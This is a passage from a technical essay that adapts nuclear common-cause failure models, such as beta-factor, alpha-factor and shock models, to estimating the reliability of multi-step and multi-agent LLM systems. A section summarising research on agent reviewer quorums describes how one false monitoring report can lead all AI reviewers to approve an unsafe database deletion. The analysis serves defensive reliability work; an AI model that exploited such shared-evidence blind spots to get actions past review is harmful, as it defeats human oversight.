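| Missing skill | Every step that needs the skill, early or late | Repeated failures at one kind of operation, in this run and in others, while other steps go well |
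| False shared evidence | Every step or agent that relies on the same document, measurement or search result | Sound reasoning from a wrong premise, with the same source behind each wrong step |
| Broken tool | Every step that calls the tool while it is faulty | Error messages, or empty or stale results, often in unrelated runs at the same time |
| Wrong early assumption kept in context | Later steps that depend on the assumption | A guess in one message that later messages repeat as fact |

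The *context* in the last row is the text the model receives as input for its next output, including its own earlier messages. An assumption that enters at step 5 can affect steps 6 to 20 but not steps 1 to 4, so the analyst has to place it beneath the later steps only. A misread goal is usually present from the start.

Evidence on how agents fail comes mostly from people reading logs. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven open-source frameworks in which several language-model agents divide a task among themselves. Their annotators read more than 150 runs from five of the frameworks and derived categories from what they saw, instead of starting with a list. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three classes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the annotators was 0.24 in the first round and reached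 0.88 after they revised the definitions. A language model that applied the finished categories agreed with the experts at 0.77. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the collection has since grown to 1,642 runs.

Several of the failure modes that Cemri and colleagues recorded fit the list of causes. "Disobey task specification" made up 11 per cent of the recorded failures and "fail to ask for clarification" 12 per cent, and either can be a sign of a misread goal. "Loss of conversation history" made up 3 per cent. Missing, incomplete or incorrect verification, which lets other errors through, made up about 13 per cent.

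A team shouldn't use these percentages as probabilities in a fault tree, however. They add up to 100, so they are shares of the recorded failures, not the chance that a run contains one. They also depend heavily on the sample or the labelling. In a second diagram in the same paper, "fail to ask for clarification" accounts for 2 per cent instead of 12, and "incorrect verification" for 14 instead of 7. The systems also ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, which newer models have long surpassed.

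A failure mode also differs from a cause. The most common mode was step repetition, at 17 per cent, and an agent may repeat a step because it lacks a skill, a tool returns nothing, or it has lost its record of having done the step. None of the 14 modes is specifically a missing skill or a broken tool. MAST is therefore more useful as a list of signs to look for than as a list of basic events.

The agents' setup determines which of these failures they can share. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the failures in MAST with those among agents that keep separate contexts. Loss of conversation history, conversation reset and step repetition all require a shared process, so they have no counterpart among these agents. Separating the contexts removes a shared cause, but a false document that both agents read can still mislead them both.

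*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses such false evidence in systems where several agents must approve an action. It groups the possible faults into five kinds: observation, retrieval, tools, derivation (a conclusion worked out from earlier data) and computation. In one test task, the proposed action is to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring service reports no active queries, but there are three. All reviewers who rely on that service, however many, have the same reason to approve the deletion. Network records and the database's own status report would have revealed the traffic.

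For each arrangement, He and Yu find the smallest number of root faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If approval takes three votes out of five and one stale measurement reaches three reviewers, the number is one. This is close to the size of the smallest minimal cut set, except that a fault can reach a reviewer without causing it to approve wrongly.

He and Yu also ran a simulation in which two approvals out of three sufficed. When all three reviewers saw the same false evidence, unsafe actions went through in 97 per cent of cases, whether the reviewers had the same model label or different ones. When each reviewer had separate evidence, only one saw the false version, and the rate fell to 6.7 per cent. He and Yu chose the simulated reviewers' failure probabilities, so the result confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence about real models. They have published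 120 tasks for testing real models, but without results from language models.

False evidence can also arise inside a chain of agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequential pipeline that produced a confident probability because its later stages did not check whether the evidence from earlier stages was substantive. By the repair test, this is partly a cascade, although an analyst could treat the evidence as a condition the later stages share, just as they share a reading of the request.

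A tool outage, like the test server outage mentioned earlier, needs its own basic event, or the team will mistake an infrastructure fault for a weakness of the agent. In the 1988 guide's terms, a step that goes wrong because the database connection is down is "functionally unavailable" rather than failed, like a working pump without power.

Steps that went right also help rule out shared causes. Krcal and Bäckström discuss software that treats a passed test on one component as ruling out any common-cause failure that includes it. Similarly, if the agent's help page correctly describes a download of the rows on the screen, a misread goal is unlikely to explain a wrong query. The inference is weaker when a cause spoils only some of the steps it reaches.

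Where the log is ambiguous, the team can rerun the task with one thing changed. If correcting the request's wording also fixes the query, the tests and the help page, the misreading was very probably the common cause of their errors. If only the query improves, the team should look for another cause. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) surveys methods for finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. One of them, AgenTracer, trains a model on runs that its developers annotated by replaying them with changes and by deliberately inserting faults.

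### A writer and a reviewer on the same model

Suppose the team now uses two agents for the export feature. A writer builds it, and a reviewer either accepts it or sends it back for correction. Both run on the same model and receive the same request. The top event is that the team gets a wrong feature, which requires that the writer gets it wrong AND that the reviewer fails to catch it. The tree has four basic events, with probabilities assumed for illustration:

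- G, both agents misread the goal: 0.04
- K, both agents lack a skill that the task needs: 0.03
- W, the writer makes an error of its own: 0.15
- R, the reviewer misses an error for a reason of its own: 0.20

The writer fails if G, K or W occurs, and the reviewer fails if G, K or R occurs. The tree is therefore

top event = (G + K + W) · (G + K + R)

Multiplying out gives nine terms. G·G is just G, and G absorbs every other term that contains it. K does the same, and the only term left with neither is W·R:

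top event = G + K + W·R

The minimal cut sets are {G}, {K} and {W, R}. The reviewer protects the team against the writer's own errors, but either shared cause, G or K, causes failure by itself.

The three cut sets have probabilities of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, so the rare-event sum is 0.10. They have no events in common, so the exact formula applies:

P(top event) = 1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.097

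The team gets a wrong feature in 9.7 per cent of runs. The writer's overall failure rate is 1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.85, or 20.8 per cent, and the reviewer's is 1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.80, or 25.5 per cent. An analyst who had only these two rates would multiply them and expect a wrong feature in 5.3 per cent of runs.

The gap arises because the writer's errors are concentrated in tasks where the two agents share a misreading or a missing skill, and the reviewer never catches errors in those tasks. Averaged over all tasks, the reviewer would miss an error 25.5 per cent of the time, but it misses 9.7/20.8, or about 46 per cent, of the errors the writer actually makes.

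The team can also use the cut sets to decide what to work on. Halving the reviewer's own misses, from 0.20 to 0.10, would lower the failure rate from 9.7 to 8.3 per cent, and eliminating them would lower it to 6.9 per cent. Halving the probability of each shared cause would lower it to 6.4 per cent, even though the shared causes are much rarer than the reviewer's own misses. Clearer instructions or a question to the team before work begins may therefore help more than a more careful reviewer.

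### How the tree goes wrong

The same example shows how much damage some common mistakes do.

| Version of the tree | Predicted failure rate |
|---|---|
| Correct tree | 9.7% |
| Missing skill left out | 6.9% |
| Missing skill left out, own errors raised to match the overall rates | 7.8% |
| Overall rates entered as the agents' own errors | 11.8% |
| Misread goal entered separately for each agent | 7.1% |
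| Both shared causes entered separately for each agent | 5.3% |

A team might omit the missing skill from the tree because it tested its agents on tasks that never used the background job system. The tree would imply that the writer fails in 18.4 per cent of runs, and the team may notice that the real figure is 20.8. It might then raise the writer's and the reviewer's own error rates until both overall rates match the real ones. That would make the omission harder to find, because the predicted failure rate for the pair would still be about two percentage points too low, and the team could discover this only from data on joint failures.

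An incomplete list of shared causes tends to make redundancy look better than it is, as He and Yu's simulation illustrates. They credited three reviewers on one model with needing two separate faults to defeat, provided that each reviewer had its own evidence. But, as they acknowledge, they left faults of the model itself off the list for that comparison, and one such fault would expose all three reviewers at once. They also prove that adding newly discovered shared causes to such a list can never raise the resilience credited to a voting system.

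Double counting raises the prediction instead. The writer's measured failure rate of 20.8 per cent already includes runs in which both agents misread the goal. If the analyst enters it as the writer's *own* error rate, does the same for the reviewer, and then adds G and K, the prediction rises to 11.8 per cent. There is an easy check. The events beneath each part should reproduce its measured failure rate, and here they give the writer a rate of 26.3 per cent. Krcal and Bäckström build the same condition into their formulas by requiring a component's independent and common-cause failures to add up to its original failure probability. (At an agent's failure rates, plain addition is too crude: 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.15 is 0.22, while the correct combination is 0.208.)

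Overlapping groups can also cause double counting. If the permission check belongs to one group because of a skill and to another because of a document, it gets common-cause events from both. An analyst who sets each group's share separately may then assign the check more failures than it has. Reactor analysts face a similar difficulty, and *Common-Cause Component Group Modeling Issues in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* lists the modelling of multiple groups as an unresolved issue in their field.

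The last mistake is to enter one cause as several independent events. An analyst who goes through the agents one at a time may write "writer misreads goal" and "reviewer misreads goal", each with probability 0.04. The simplification rules cannot merge events with different names, so a joint misreading is modelled as a coincidence and the prediction falls to 7.1 per cent. He and Yu describe a less obvious case, in which two reviewers query software interfaces that look independent but read from the same database, so one fault there misleads both reviewers. They therefore require analysts to trace causes back to common ancestors, give each cause a single identifier, and state where the analysis stops.

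If it is unclear whether two sources share an origin, He and Yu assume that they do. This assumption is cautious for a vote or a review, but it can be incautious for a series of steps, because shared failures raise the predicted success rate if the step rates stay fixed.

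## Putting numbers on a shared cause with the beta factor and its extensions

A fault tree needs a probability for every shared cause. A step's failure rate doesn't give this probability, because it includes both failures shared with other steps and failures of that step alone. Reactor engineers have several formulas for separating the two, which differ mainly in how many parts a shared cause can disable at once.

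### The beta factor

The simplest formula takes a group of parts that each fail with probability q, and allows two ways to fail. With probability c, a shared cause occurs and fails every part in the group. Otherwise each part fails by itself, independently of the rest, with probability q_I. (Here c is the probability of a cause, not the covariance it stood for earlier.) A part's total failure probability is then

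q = c + (1 − c)q_I

The beta factor is the shared part of this total, c/q. If an analyst knows q and β, the other two quantities follow:

c = βq

q_I = (q − c)/(1 − c)

Suppose q = 0.01 and β = 0.1. Then c is 0.001 and q_I is about 0.009. Two redundant parts both fail if the shared cause occurs, or if it does not and each part fails by itself:

P(both fail) = c + (1 − c)q_I² = 0.001 + 0.00008

which is about 0.0011, compared with 0.0001 for independent parts. A cause behind only a tenth of each part's failures makes the pair fail about 11 times as often.

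In a series of N steps, the run succeeds if the shared cause does not occur and no step fails by itself:

P(all succeed) = (1 − c)(1 − q_I)ᴺ

Since 1 − q_I equals (1 − q)/(1 − c), the same result can be written as

P(all succeed) = (1 − q)ᴺ / (1 − c)ᴺ⁻¹

The numerator is the independence product, which counts the shared cause once for every step. The denominator removes all but one of those counts.

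The table applies both formulas to parts that fail 5 per cent of the time. The last column covers three attempts of which only one has to work, and uses the formula c + (1 − c)q_I³.

| β | Probability of the shared cause (c) | 20 steps all succeed | Three redundant attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.358 | 0.000125 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.394 | 0.0051 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.580 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.860 | 0.045 |
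| 1 | 0.050 | 0.950 | 0.050 |

A team that ignored a β of 0.1 would underestimate the 20-step run's chance of success by less than four percentage points. For the three attempts, it would underestimate the chance that all of them fail by a factor of 41. A rough guess at a small β may therefore be good enough for a chain of steps, but not for retries.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses (1 − β)q for a part's own failures, which is simpler than the exact q_I and accurate when failures are rare. At an agent's failure rates, the difference is small but noticeable. For β = 0.5, the simpler split gives a 20-step success rate of 0.588 instead of 0.580.

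When failures are rare, the beta factor is also close to a more familiar quantity, the correlation between the failures of two parts in the group. That correlation is β(1 − q)/(1 − c). Li's correlation of 0.298, between two stages that each failed 5 per cent of the time, corresponds to a β of about 0.31.

If the steps have different failure rates, c is still the same for all of them, but each step has its own β. The independence product in the numerator becomes the product of the steps' own success rates, and the denominator doesn't change. The only restriction is that c cannot exceed the failure rate of the most reliable step, because the shared cause makes that step fail too.

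### Causes that fail only some of the parts

Most common-cause events in reactor records did not disable the whole group of components. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives yearly counts from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's database that total 405 events between 1997 and 2020. Only 69 of these, or 17 per cent, were what engineers call complete, meaning that every component in the group failed.

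The beta factor model assumes that every shared-cause failure disables all the parts. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, this makes its results only slightly conservative in some cases for up to three or four redundant parts, and generally conservative for more. Conservative here means that the model overstates the risk for redundant equipment. For a series of steps, the same assumption understates the risk because it assigns the failures to fewer runs than they actually affect.

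Suppose each of 20 steps fails 5 per cent of the time and half of those failures are shared. If a single cause fails all 20 steps together, the success rate is 0.580, as in the table. If the steps form four blocks of five, each with its own shared cause, it is 0.538. If they form ten pairs, it is 0.462. Each step's failure rate and the shared fraction are the same in all three cases, so those two numbers alone do not determine the success rate.

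More detailed models therefore give separate probabilities to events of different sizes. For a group of three identical parts, let Q₁ be the probability that a given part fails alone, Q₂ the probability of an event that fails a given pair and spares the third part, and Q₃ the probability of an event that fails all three. Each part belongs to two pairs, so

q = Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃

The *multiple Greek letter model* replaces the Q's with fractions:

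β = (2Q₂ + Q₃)/q

γ = Q₃/(2Q₂ + Q₃)

Here β has a slightly wider meaning than before. It is the share of a part's failure probability that involves at least one other part, and γ is the share of those joint failures that involve all three. If γ is 1, the model reduces to the ordinary beta factor. Larger groups need further letters, starting with δ for a group of four. To get back to the probabilities that a fault tree needs, the analyst uses

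Q₁ = (1 − β)q

Q₂ = ½β(1 − γ)q

Q₃ = βγq

The *alpha-factor model* describes the same three probabilities by counting events instead of failed parts. A group of three has three possible single failures, three possible pairs and one possible triple, so with T = 3Q₁ + 3Q₂ + Q₃,

α₁ = 3Q₁/T

α₂ = 3Q₂/T

α₃ = Q₃/T

Each α is the fraction of failure events that fail exactly that many parts, which an analyst can estimate directly from a list of events. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives this as the reason for introducing the model, since rigorous estimates of the Greek letters are harder to obtain. With A = α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃, the average number of parts that fail in an event, the probabilities are

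Q₁ = α₁q/A

Q₂ = α₂q/A

Q₃ = 3α₃q/A

Fractions of events are easy to confuse with fractions of component failures. Suppose that of 100 recorded failure events, 90 involved one component, 6 involved two and 4 involved all three. Shared causes account for 10 per cent of the events. But the events include 114 component failures, 24 of which occurred alongside at least one other, so β is 24/114, or 0.21. Of those 24, 12 occurred in triples, so γ is 0.5. An analyst who used the 10 per cent figure as β would understate the shared fraction of component failures by about half.

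If q is 0.05, these values make Q₃ about 0.0053. All three redundant parts can also fail through a combination of events that each disable one or two parts, which brings the total probability of losing all three to about 0.0056. The ordinary beta factor with β = 0.21 would give 0.0106, nearly twice as much, because it counts failures of two parts as failures of all three.

The *multiple beta-factor model*, which Rausand and Lundteigen describe as part of the Norwegian PDS method, uses expert judgement to answer the same question. If two parts have failed from a shared cause, the method's 2013 version assigns a probability of 0.5 that the third has failed too. The common-cause contribution is 0.5βq for a group of three that needs one working part, and 2βq for a group that needs two. The ordinary beta factor gives βq in both cases, so it does not reflect that a shared cause is more likely to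 defeat a two-of-three vote than a rule that accepts any working part.

These models work well for three pumps but scale badly to a run of 20 steps, which would need 19 fractions in addition to q. Nobody is likely to have enough recorded failures to estimate them all. The fractions also depend on the size of the group, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns against using fractions from one group size for another. A team therefore can't measure them on 10-step tasks and apply them to 20-step ones.

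### Shocks and missing skills

A *common-shock model* represents the cause itself. In Marshall and Olkin's general form (1967), every subset of parts can have its own fatal shock, so 20 steps allow over a million possible shocks. The *binomial failure rate model* needs only a few parameters for a group of any size. Rausand and Lundteigen credit it to Vesely (1977), and Atwood later developed its statistics.

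In the version that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends, a part can fail in three ways. It can fail by itself, with probability q_I. A *non-lethal shock* can occur, with probability μ, after which each part fails independently with probability p. Or a *lethal shock* can occur, with probability ω, and fail every part. For a group of three, when all these probabilities are small,

Q₁ = q_I + μp(1 − p)²

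Q₂ = μp²(1 − p)

Q₃ = μp³ + ω

The original model had no lethal shocks. Users added them because the model tended to underestimate the chance that many parts of a highly redundant system would fail together. With μ = 0, only the lethal shock remains, and the model becomes the beta factor with c = ω.

In an example by Rausand and Lundteigen, each non-lethal shock causes each of three channels to fail independently with probability 0.2. All three fail in 0.8 per cent of shocks, and at least two fail in 10.4 per cent. A system that needs two working channels therefore loses its function to a shock 13 times as often as a system that needs only one.

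For a multi-step run, μ and ω become probabilities per run, and the formula for success is

P(all succeed) = (1 − q_I)ᴺ × (1 − ω) × [(1 − μ) + μ(1 − p)ᴺ]

The expression in square brackets averages over runs without the non-lethal shock, which are unaffected by it, and runs with the shock, in which every step has to survive it.

A missing skill usually resembles a non-lethal shock. Some steps of the export feature don't use the background job system, and on those that do, an agent that cannot operate it may still succeed by copying a working example from elsewhere in the program or guessing correctly. A misread goal is closer to a lethal shock, at least for the steps whose correctness depends on what the team meant.

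Suppose 20 per cent of runs need a skill that the model lacks, and in those runs each step fails with probability 0.3 because of it. In all runs, each step also has a slip rate of 0.005. A 20-step run then succeeds with probability

0.995²⁰ × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7²⁰) = 0.905 × 0.800

or about 72 per cent. The per-step failure rate is 1 − 0.995 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.3), or 6.5 per cent, and the independence product based on it is only 26 per cent. The product spreads the missing skill's failures thinly over all runs, whereas they actually fall in the fifth of runs that need the skill.

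An analyst could try to describe the same situation with a beta factor. A β of 0.80 reproduces the 72 per cent exactly enough for 20 steps, but it fails at other lengths:

| Steps in the run | Independence product | Beta factor, β = 0.80 | Non-lethal shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.935 | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| 5 | 0.716 | 0.886 | 0.813 |
| 20 | 0.262 | 0.724 | 0.724 |
| 50 | 0.035 | 0.483 | 0.623 |

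In a short run, an agent without the skill often succeeds by luck on some steps but rarely on all of them. The beta factor assumes that the steps fail together, so it predicts too many clean runs. By 20 steps, nearly every run that needs the skill has failed, and after that only slips reduce the success rate further. The beta factor can't represent this pattern, so it needs a slip rate of 1.3 per cent instead of 0.5 to match the overall failure rate, and its predicted success rate then falls too quickly in long runs.

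The same β is even less accurate for redundancy. Three redundant parts with the failure probabilities in this example would all fail 0.56 per cent of the time, while the beta factor would predict 5.2 per cent. A β fitted to one kind of system therefore predicts failures in the other poorly.

A weakness of the non-lethal shock is that it gives every step of an affected run the same chance of failure, p. An agent that partly understands the job system might rarely fail, while one that has never seen it might nearly always fail. An analyst can use several shocks with different values of p, but this adds parameters.

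For equipment, the shock rate is the hardest parameter to estimate because, as Rausand and Lundteigen note, someone would have to record even the shocks that caused no failures. This may be less of a problem for agents, because a reader can often see from the task that it needs the background job system, even in a run where every step was correct.

### Choosing β without failure data

Designers often have to choose β before a system has ever failed. They usually use a checklist in Part 6 of IEC 61508, the international safety standard. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat say the beta factor is the de facto model because this standard includes it.

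Rausand and Lundteigen group the checklist's 37 questions about defences against common causes by subject. Twenty concern the physical design, such as whether the channels are separate and of different types. Three concern analysis of past and possible failures, ten concern procedures, training and other human matters, and four concern the environment. Each "yes" earns points, and the total determines β. β lies between 0.5 and 5 per cent for logic solvers, the units that process the signals, and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

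These figures are less precise than they look. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous even to designers, that the standard does not explain the points, and that improving the answers to one or a few questions leaves β unchanged. Humphreys proposed an older checklist in 1987 that rates eight factors from worst to best and converts the total into a β between 0.001 and 0.30. Those ratings also relied on expert judgement.

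Failure records give values in a similar range for some equipment. Ma and colleagues cite a generic α₂ of 0.0107 for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. In a group of two pumps, about 1 per cent of failure events therefore involve both. Counting failed pumps rather than events gives a β of about 2 per cent.

An AI team should not borrow any of these numbers. In the earlier example of a misread goal, the misreading occurred in 2 per cent of runs and the step failure rate was 0.0298, so β = 0.02/0.0298 = 0.67. That is more than twice the value Humphreys assigned to the worst equipment. The example's numbers are invented, but one model does carry out all the steps with the same reading of the request, which is a tighter coupling than most designers would allow between redundant safety channels. Using β = 0.1, the top of the IEC range, would give a predicted success rate of 0.58 for the 20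 steps instead of 0.80.

A checklist may still be useful. A team could ask whether the steps use different sources of evidence, whether someone confirms the goal before work starts, and whether the reviewer runs on a different model. The answers would help the team find shared causes, but converting them into a value of β would be guesswork until someone has compared them with measured joint failures.

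### What a ratio leaves out

The beta-factor, Greek letter and alpha-factor models are all *ratio models*. They describe joint failures as fractions of a part's total failures, without representing how the failures happen. Engineers can therefore take the total failure rate from their own plant, where records of single failures may be plentiful, and the fractions from an industry-wide database. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* describes the alpha-factor model as relying on an empirical ratio between independent and common-cause failures.

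Such a ratio carries over to a new system only if shared and independent failures change in proportion. Suppose a new version of the coding agent in the misread-goal example makes half as many slips but misreads the goal just as often. The step failure rate drops from 0.0298 to 0.0249, and β rises from 0.67 to 0.80. If the team kept the old β, it would wrongly calculate that misreadings had fallen from 2 to 1.7 per cent of runs. The probability c would have carried over unchanged. For causes that a team can name, recording how often each one occurs is therefore safer than recording its share of all failures.

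Ratios also differ between kinds of equipment, which limits how widely any one ratio can be applied. Ma and colleagues compared starting values for pumps, valves, strainers and generators with the generic values for all components. The alpha factors were 40 to 70 per cent lower for pumps and generators, 20 to 100 per cent higher for valves, and two to three times higher for strainers. The differences shrank but remained after the analysts updated the values with observed failures. There is no obvious reason to expect ratios to be more uniform across AI tasks such as writing database queries and operating a web browser.

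Ratio models usually also assume *symmetry*, meaning that all parts have the same failure rate and all groups of a given size are equally likely to fail together. In the export task, the permission check is much more likely to fail with the query than with the date formatting, because the check and the query both depend on which rows the team meant. A symmetric model gives every pair the same probability of failing together. This might not affect a prediction for the whole run very much, but it would mislead a team using the model to decide which steps to check after finding an error.

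The same decision also depends on what caused the observed failure, which an ordinary ratio cannot take into account. In the misread-goal example, β implies a 67 per cent chance that a step's failure came from a cause that spoiled the whole run. If the log shows that the step failed only because of a misspelt column heading, there is no extra reason to suspect the other steps. But if it shows that the agent planned to export the whole table, there is extra reason to suspect almost all of them.

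Reactor analysts have the same difficulty when they assess a real event, and the nuclear industry has objected that the standard method includes causes that played no part in the event. The *causal alpha-factor model* addresses this by using separate fractions for five groups of causes. For the pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give an α₂ of 0.0347 for environmental causes, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0152 for design faults, compared with 0.0107 overall. The overall figure can be lower than all three because it is an average across all the causes, weighted by how often each occurs. When a pump fails because of its environment, its partner is therefore about three times as likely to fail with it as in an average pump failure.

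Even so, Ma and colleagues prefer fractions specific to each type of component for current use. The database's categories often don't match the deficiency being assessed, and calculating fractions by cause mixes data from dissimilar components. Common-cause events also fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, so dividing them among five causes leaves few in each group. Agents fail much more often than reactor pumps, so a team that labels causes consistently may have less trouble collecting enough data for each one.

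### Steps that belong to several groups

Overlapping groups can cause double counting in fault trees. They also cause problems in standard ratio models, because the same joint failure can have a different probability in each group.

Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, faced this problem with the software of a digital reactor trip system. Eight processors, two in each of four divisions, check sensor signals to determine whether a shutdown is needed. All eight run identical software, and the two in each division also receive the same signals. A software defect might therefore disable all eight, or only the pair whose signals trigger it.

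They used a modification of the beta factor by Kančev and Čepin, which gives each group its own β. Every group's shared cause fails all its members and nobody else, so the model doesn't count the same event twice. For a processor in two groups,

probability of its own failure = (1 − β₁ − β₂)q

For software, β was 0.429 for the group of eight processors and 0.568 for each pair, so 0.3 per cent of a processor's software failures affected that processor alone. For the hardware of the same processors, β was only 0.045 for the group and 0.123 for each pair.

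Shorthill and colleagues had no suitable operating data, so they estimated these software values with a checklist adapted from Humphreys' method. They raised the method's upper limit to 0.999, gave more weight to diversity, and replaced physical separation with the similarity of the inputs. They expected shared failures to dominate in identical software, and they note that the results match this assumption. The high values therefore reflect their considered judgement and are not evidence of how software behaves.

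Small changes in the judgement can have large effects. The group of eight and the pairs received the same software grades except for the similarity of their inputs, where they differed by one grade. That accounts for the entire difference between the betas of 0.429 and 0.568. If both groups had received the worse grade, the two betas would have added up to 1.14, and the model would have assigned each processor more shared failures than its total number of failures. Shorthill and colleagues describe remedies, including scaling the betas down so that they sum to 1. They acknowledge that the method applies only to identical parts.

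For a run of steps, it is easier to work with the probabilities of the causes directly. If the causes occur independently and each fails every step in its group, the success rate is the independence product multiplied by

1/(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹

for each cause, where c is its probability and n is the number of steps in its group. The groups may overlap, and the steps may have different failure rates, provided that the causes together do not give any step more failures than it has.

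If each of 20 steps fails 5 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, the predicted chance that all 20 succeed is 0.358. If a misreading in 2 per cent of runs causes all 20 steps to fail, the prediction rises to 0.526. If a second cause, also present in 2 per cent of runs, makes the same six steps fail each time, it rises to 0.582. Each step's overall failure rate stays at 5 per cent, so the predictions rise only because the same failures are concentrated in fewer runs.

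### Matching the model to the cause

The choice of model for a multi-step run depends mostly on which steps the cause can reach and whether it always spoils them.

| Cause | Model | Factor in the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spoils every step, such as a misread goal | Beta factor, or a lethal shock | 1 − c |
| May spoil any step but usually spares some, such as a weak grasp of the whole program | Non-lethal shock on all N steps | (1 − μ) + μ(1 − p)ᴺ |
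| Reaches only the k steps that use one skill | Non-lethal shock on those k steps, with p = 1 if it always spoils them | (1 − μ) + μ(1 − p)ᵏ |
| Slips on single steps | Independent failures | (1 − q_I)ᴺ |

The alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models are better suited to a small group of similar redundant parts, such as three attempts by the same agent, when there are enough records to show how often one, two or all three fail. The modified beta factor is an option when similar parts belong to several groups and the analyst must rely mostly on judgement.

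If the causes occur independently, the analyst can multiply the probabilities that a run avoids failure from each one. Suppose a coding agent misreads the request in 2 per cent of runs. In 20 per cent of runs the task needs the background job system, which the agent has not mastered, and each of the six steps that use it then fails with probability 0.3. Each of the run's 20 steps also has a slip rate of 0.005. The three probabilities are 0.98, 0.824 and 0.905, so the run succeeds with probability 0.73. Eliminating the misreadings would raise this to 0.745, eliminating the slips would raise it to 0.81, and teaching the agent to use the job system would raise it to 0.89.

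## Estimating the parameters from recorded runs

The earlier worked examples used invented probabilities. To replace them with measured ones, an analyst has to count joint failures, which are much rarer than single failures, and decide whether each had a single cause. Reactor analysts have done this for decades with very little data. A team that runs an agent can often collect more, because it can repeat a task as many times as its budget allows.

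### How reactor analysts count events

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimations* (Marshall, Rasmuson and Mosleh, 1998) describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts built their database. They searched the event reports that American plants filed between 1980 and 1995, along with an industry database of component failures. Two analysts checked each candidate against the four criteria for a common-cause event and coded it by fixed rules. A risk analyst and an expert from outside the laboratory then reviewed the events and results. The paper still lists the analysts' interpretation of the event reports as a source of uncertainty, usually because a report left something out.

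Analysts record their interpretation of an event as an *impact vector*. For a group of three pumps, the vector gives the probabilities that exactly one, exactly two, or all three failed. If the number of failures is clear, the vector has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. Suppose instead that one pump failed and an inspector found the same crack, less advanced, in the other two. The analyst might judge that, if the pumps had been needed, the probability of only that one failing would have been 0.7, of two failing 0.2, and of all three failing 0.1.

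Adding up the impact vectors gives n₁, n₂ and n₃, the effective numbers of events of each size. The simple estimate of each alpha factor is then

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here is an invented record of 50 events:

| Events | One pump fails | Two fail | Three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 clear single failures | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 clear double failures | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 clear triple failure | 0 | 0 | 1 |
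| 1 doubtful event | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 46.7 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Alpha factor | 0.934 | 0.044 | 0.022 |

Converting from events to failed pumps, as in the last section, gives a β of 7.7/54.4, or 0.14. α₃ would have been 0.020 if the analyst had classed the doubtful event as a single failure, and 0.040 if they had classed it as a triple failure. The judgement about a single crack can therefore double the estimate. An agent's log will often contain equally doubtful cases, such as two wrong steps where only one clearly resulted from a misread request.

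A single plant may operate for decades without a triple failure, so analysts pool records from the whole industry. According to Ma and colleagues, the current American parameters use data from 2006 to 2020, and analysts update them every five years with a moving 15-year window. They start from a *prior*, a distribution for the parameter based on broader data, and adjust it with the events recorded for the specific component and type of failure. The prior strongly affects the estimate when there are few events. The industry had only two complete common-cause failures between 2017 and 2020, and Ma and colleagues warn that analysts may need a new method if the numbers keep falling.

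### Testing the estimators on simulated failures

Plant records contained too few real events to show which estimation method was most accurate, so Kelly and Hemphill (1988), in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, simulated failure records for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They chose the true probabilities, generated up to 1,000 records for each setting, and compared the estimates with those probabilities.

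For groups of three units, nearly all the methods gave reasonable answers. For larger groups, the beta factor method could overestimate the probability of a particular joint failure, sometimes by a factor of more than 1,000 with five units and by much more in the worst cases with nine. The binomial failure rate model, which describes shocks that each unit may survive, did very well when the simulated failures followed that model and the analyst could tell which failures came from shocks. It was the best method for events too rare to appear in the record.

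Kelly and Hemphill then generated failures that did not fit the binomial model, with extra events in which two, three or all five units failed. The binomial estimates of the probability that two given units fail were about 60 per cent too low. For four given units, most estimates were more than 1,000 times too high, and more data did not help. The simplest method, which divides the number of events of each size by the operating time, had the smallest bias. However, it gives an estimate of zero for any kind of event that has not happened yet.

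The largest errors are in the estimates for joint failures with true probabilities of a few in ten million or less, which a team with a coding agent can safely ignore. The comparison between fitting and counting seems more relevant. Kelly and Hemphill recommend the beta factor for preliminary screening, and direct counts when accuracy matters and there is enough data. They also suggest directly estimating the probability that at least a given number of units fail, since risk studies often need that figure. For a series of steps, the equivalent is to count the runs in which no step failed.

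### Recording an agent's runs

The basic record is a table with one row for each run and one column for each step. The team has to score every step on the same runs. If it tests the query in one set of runs and the permission check in another, it learns how often each step fails but not whether they fail together.

Some entries will be missing because the agent stopped early or the checker crashed. Bhardwaj and colleagues label such cases separately in their software and leave them out of the rates, since counting them as successes would overstate the agent's reliability and counting them as failures would understate it. Leaving them out is only safe if the gaps are unrelated to the outcome. In one of their side experiments, a model gave no usable response in 1,365 of 2,000 attempts, mostly because its replies were empty. Those attempts would quite possibly have failed anyway, so the remaining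 635 are probably not a fair sample, as Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge.

For any two steps, the analyst can then build a *co-failure table*. Suppose a team records 400 runs of tasks that need both a query and a permission check:

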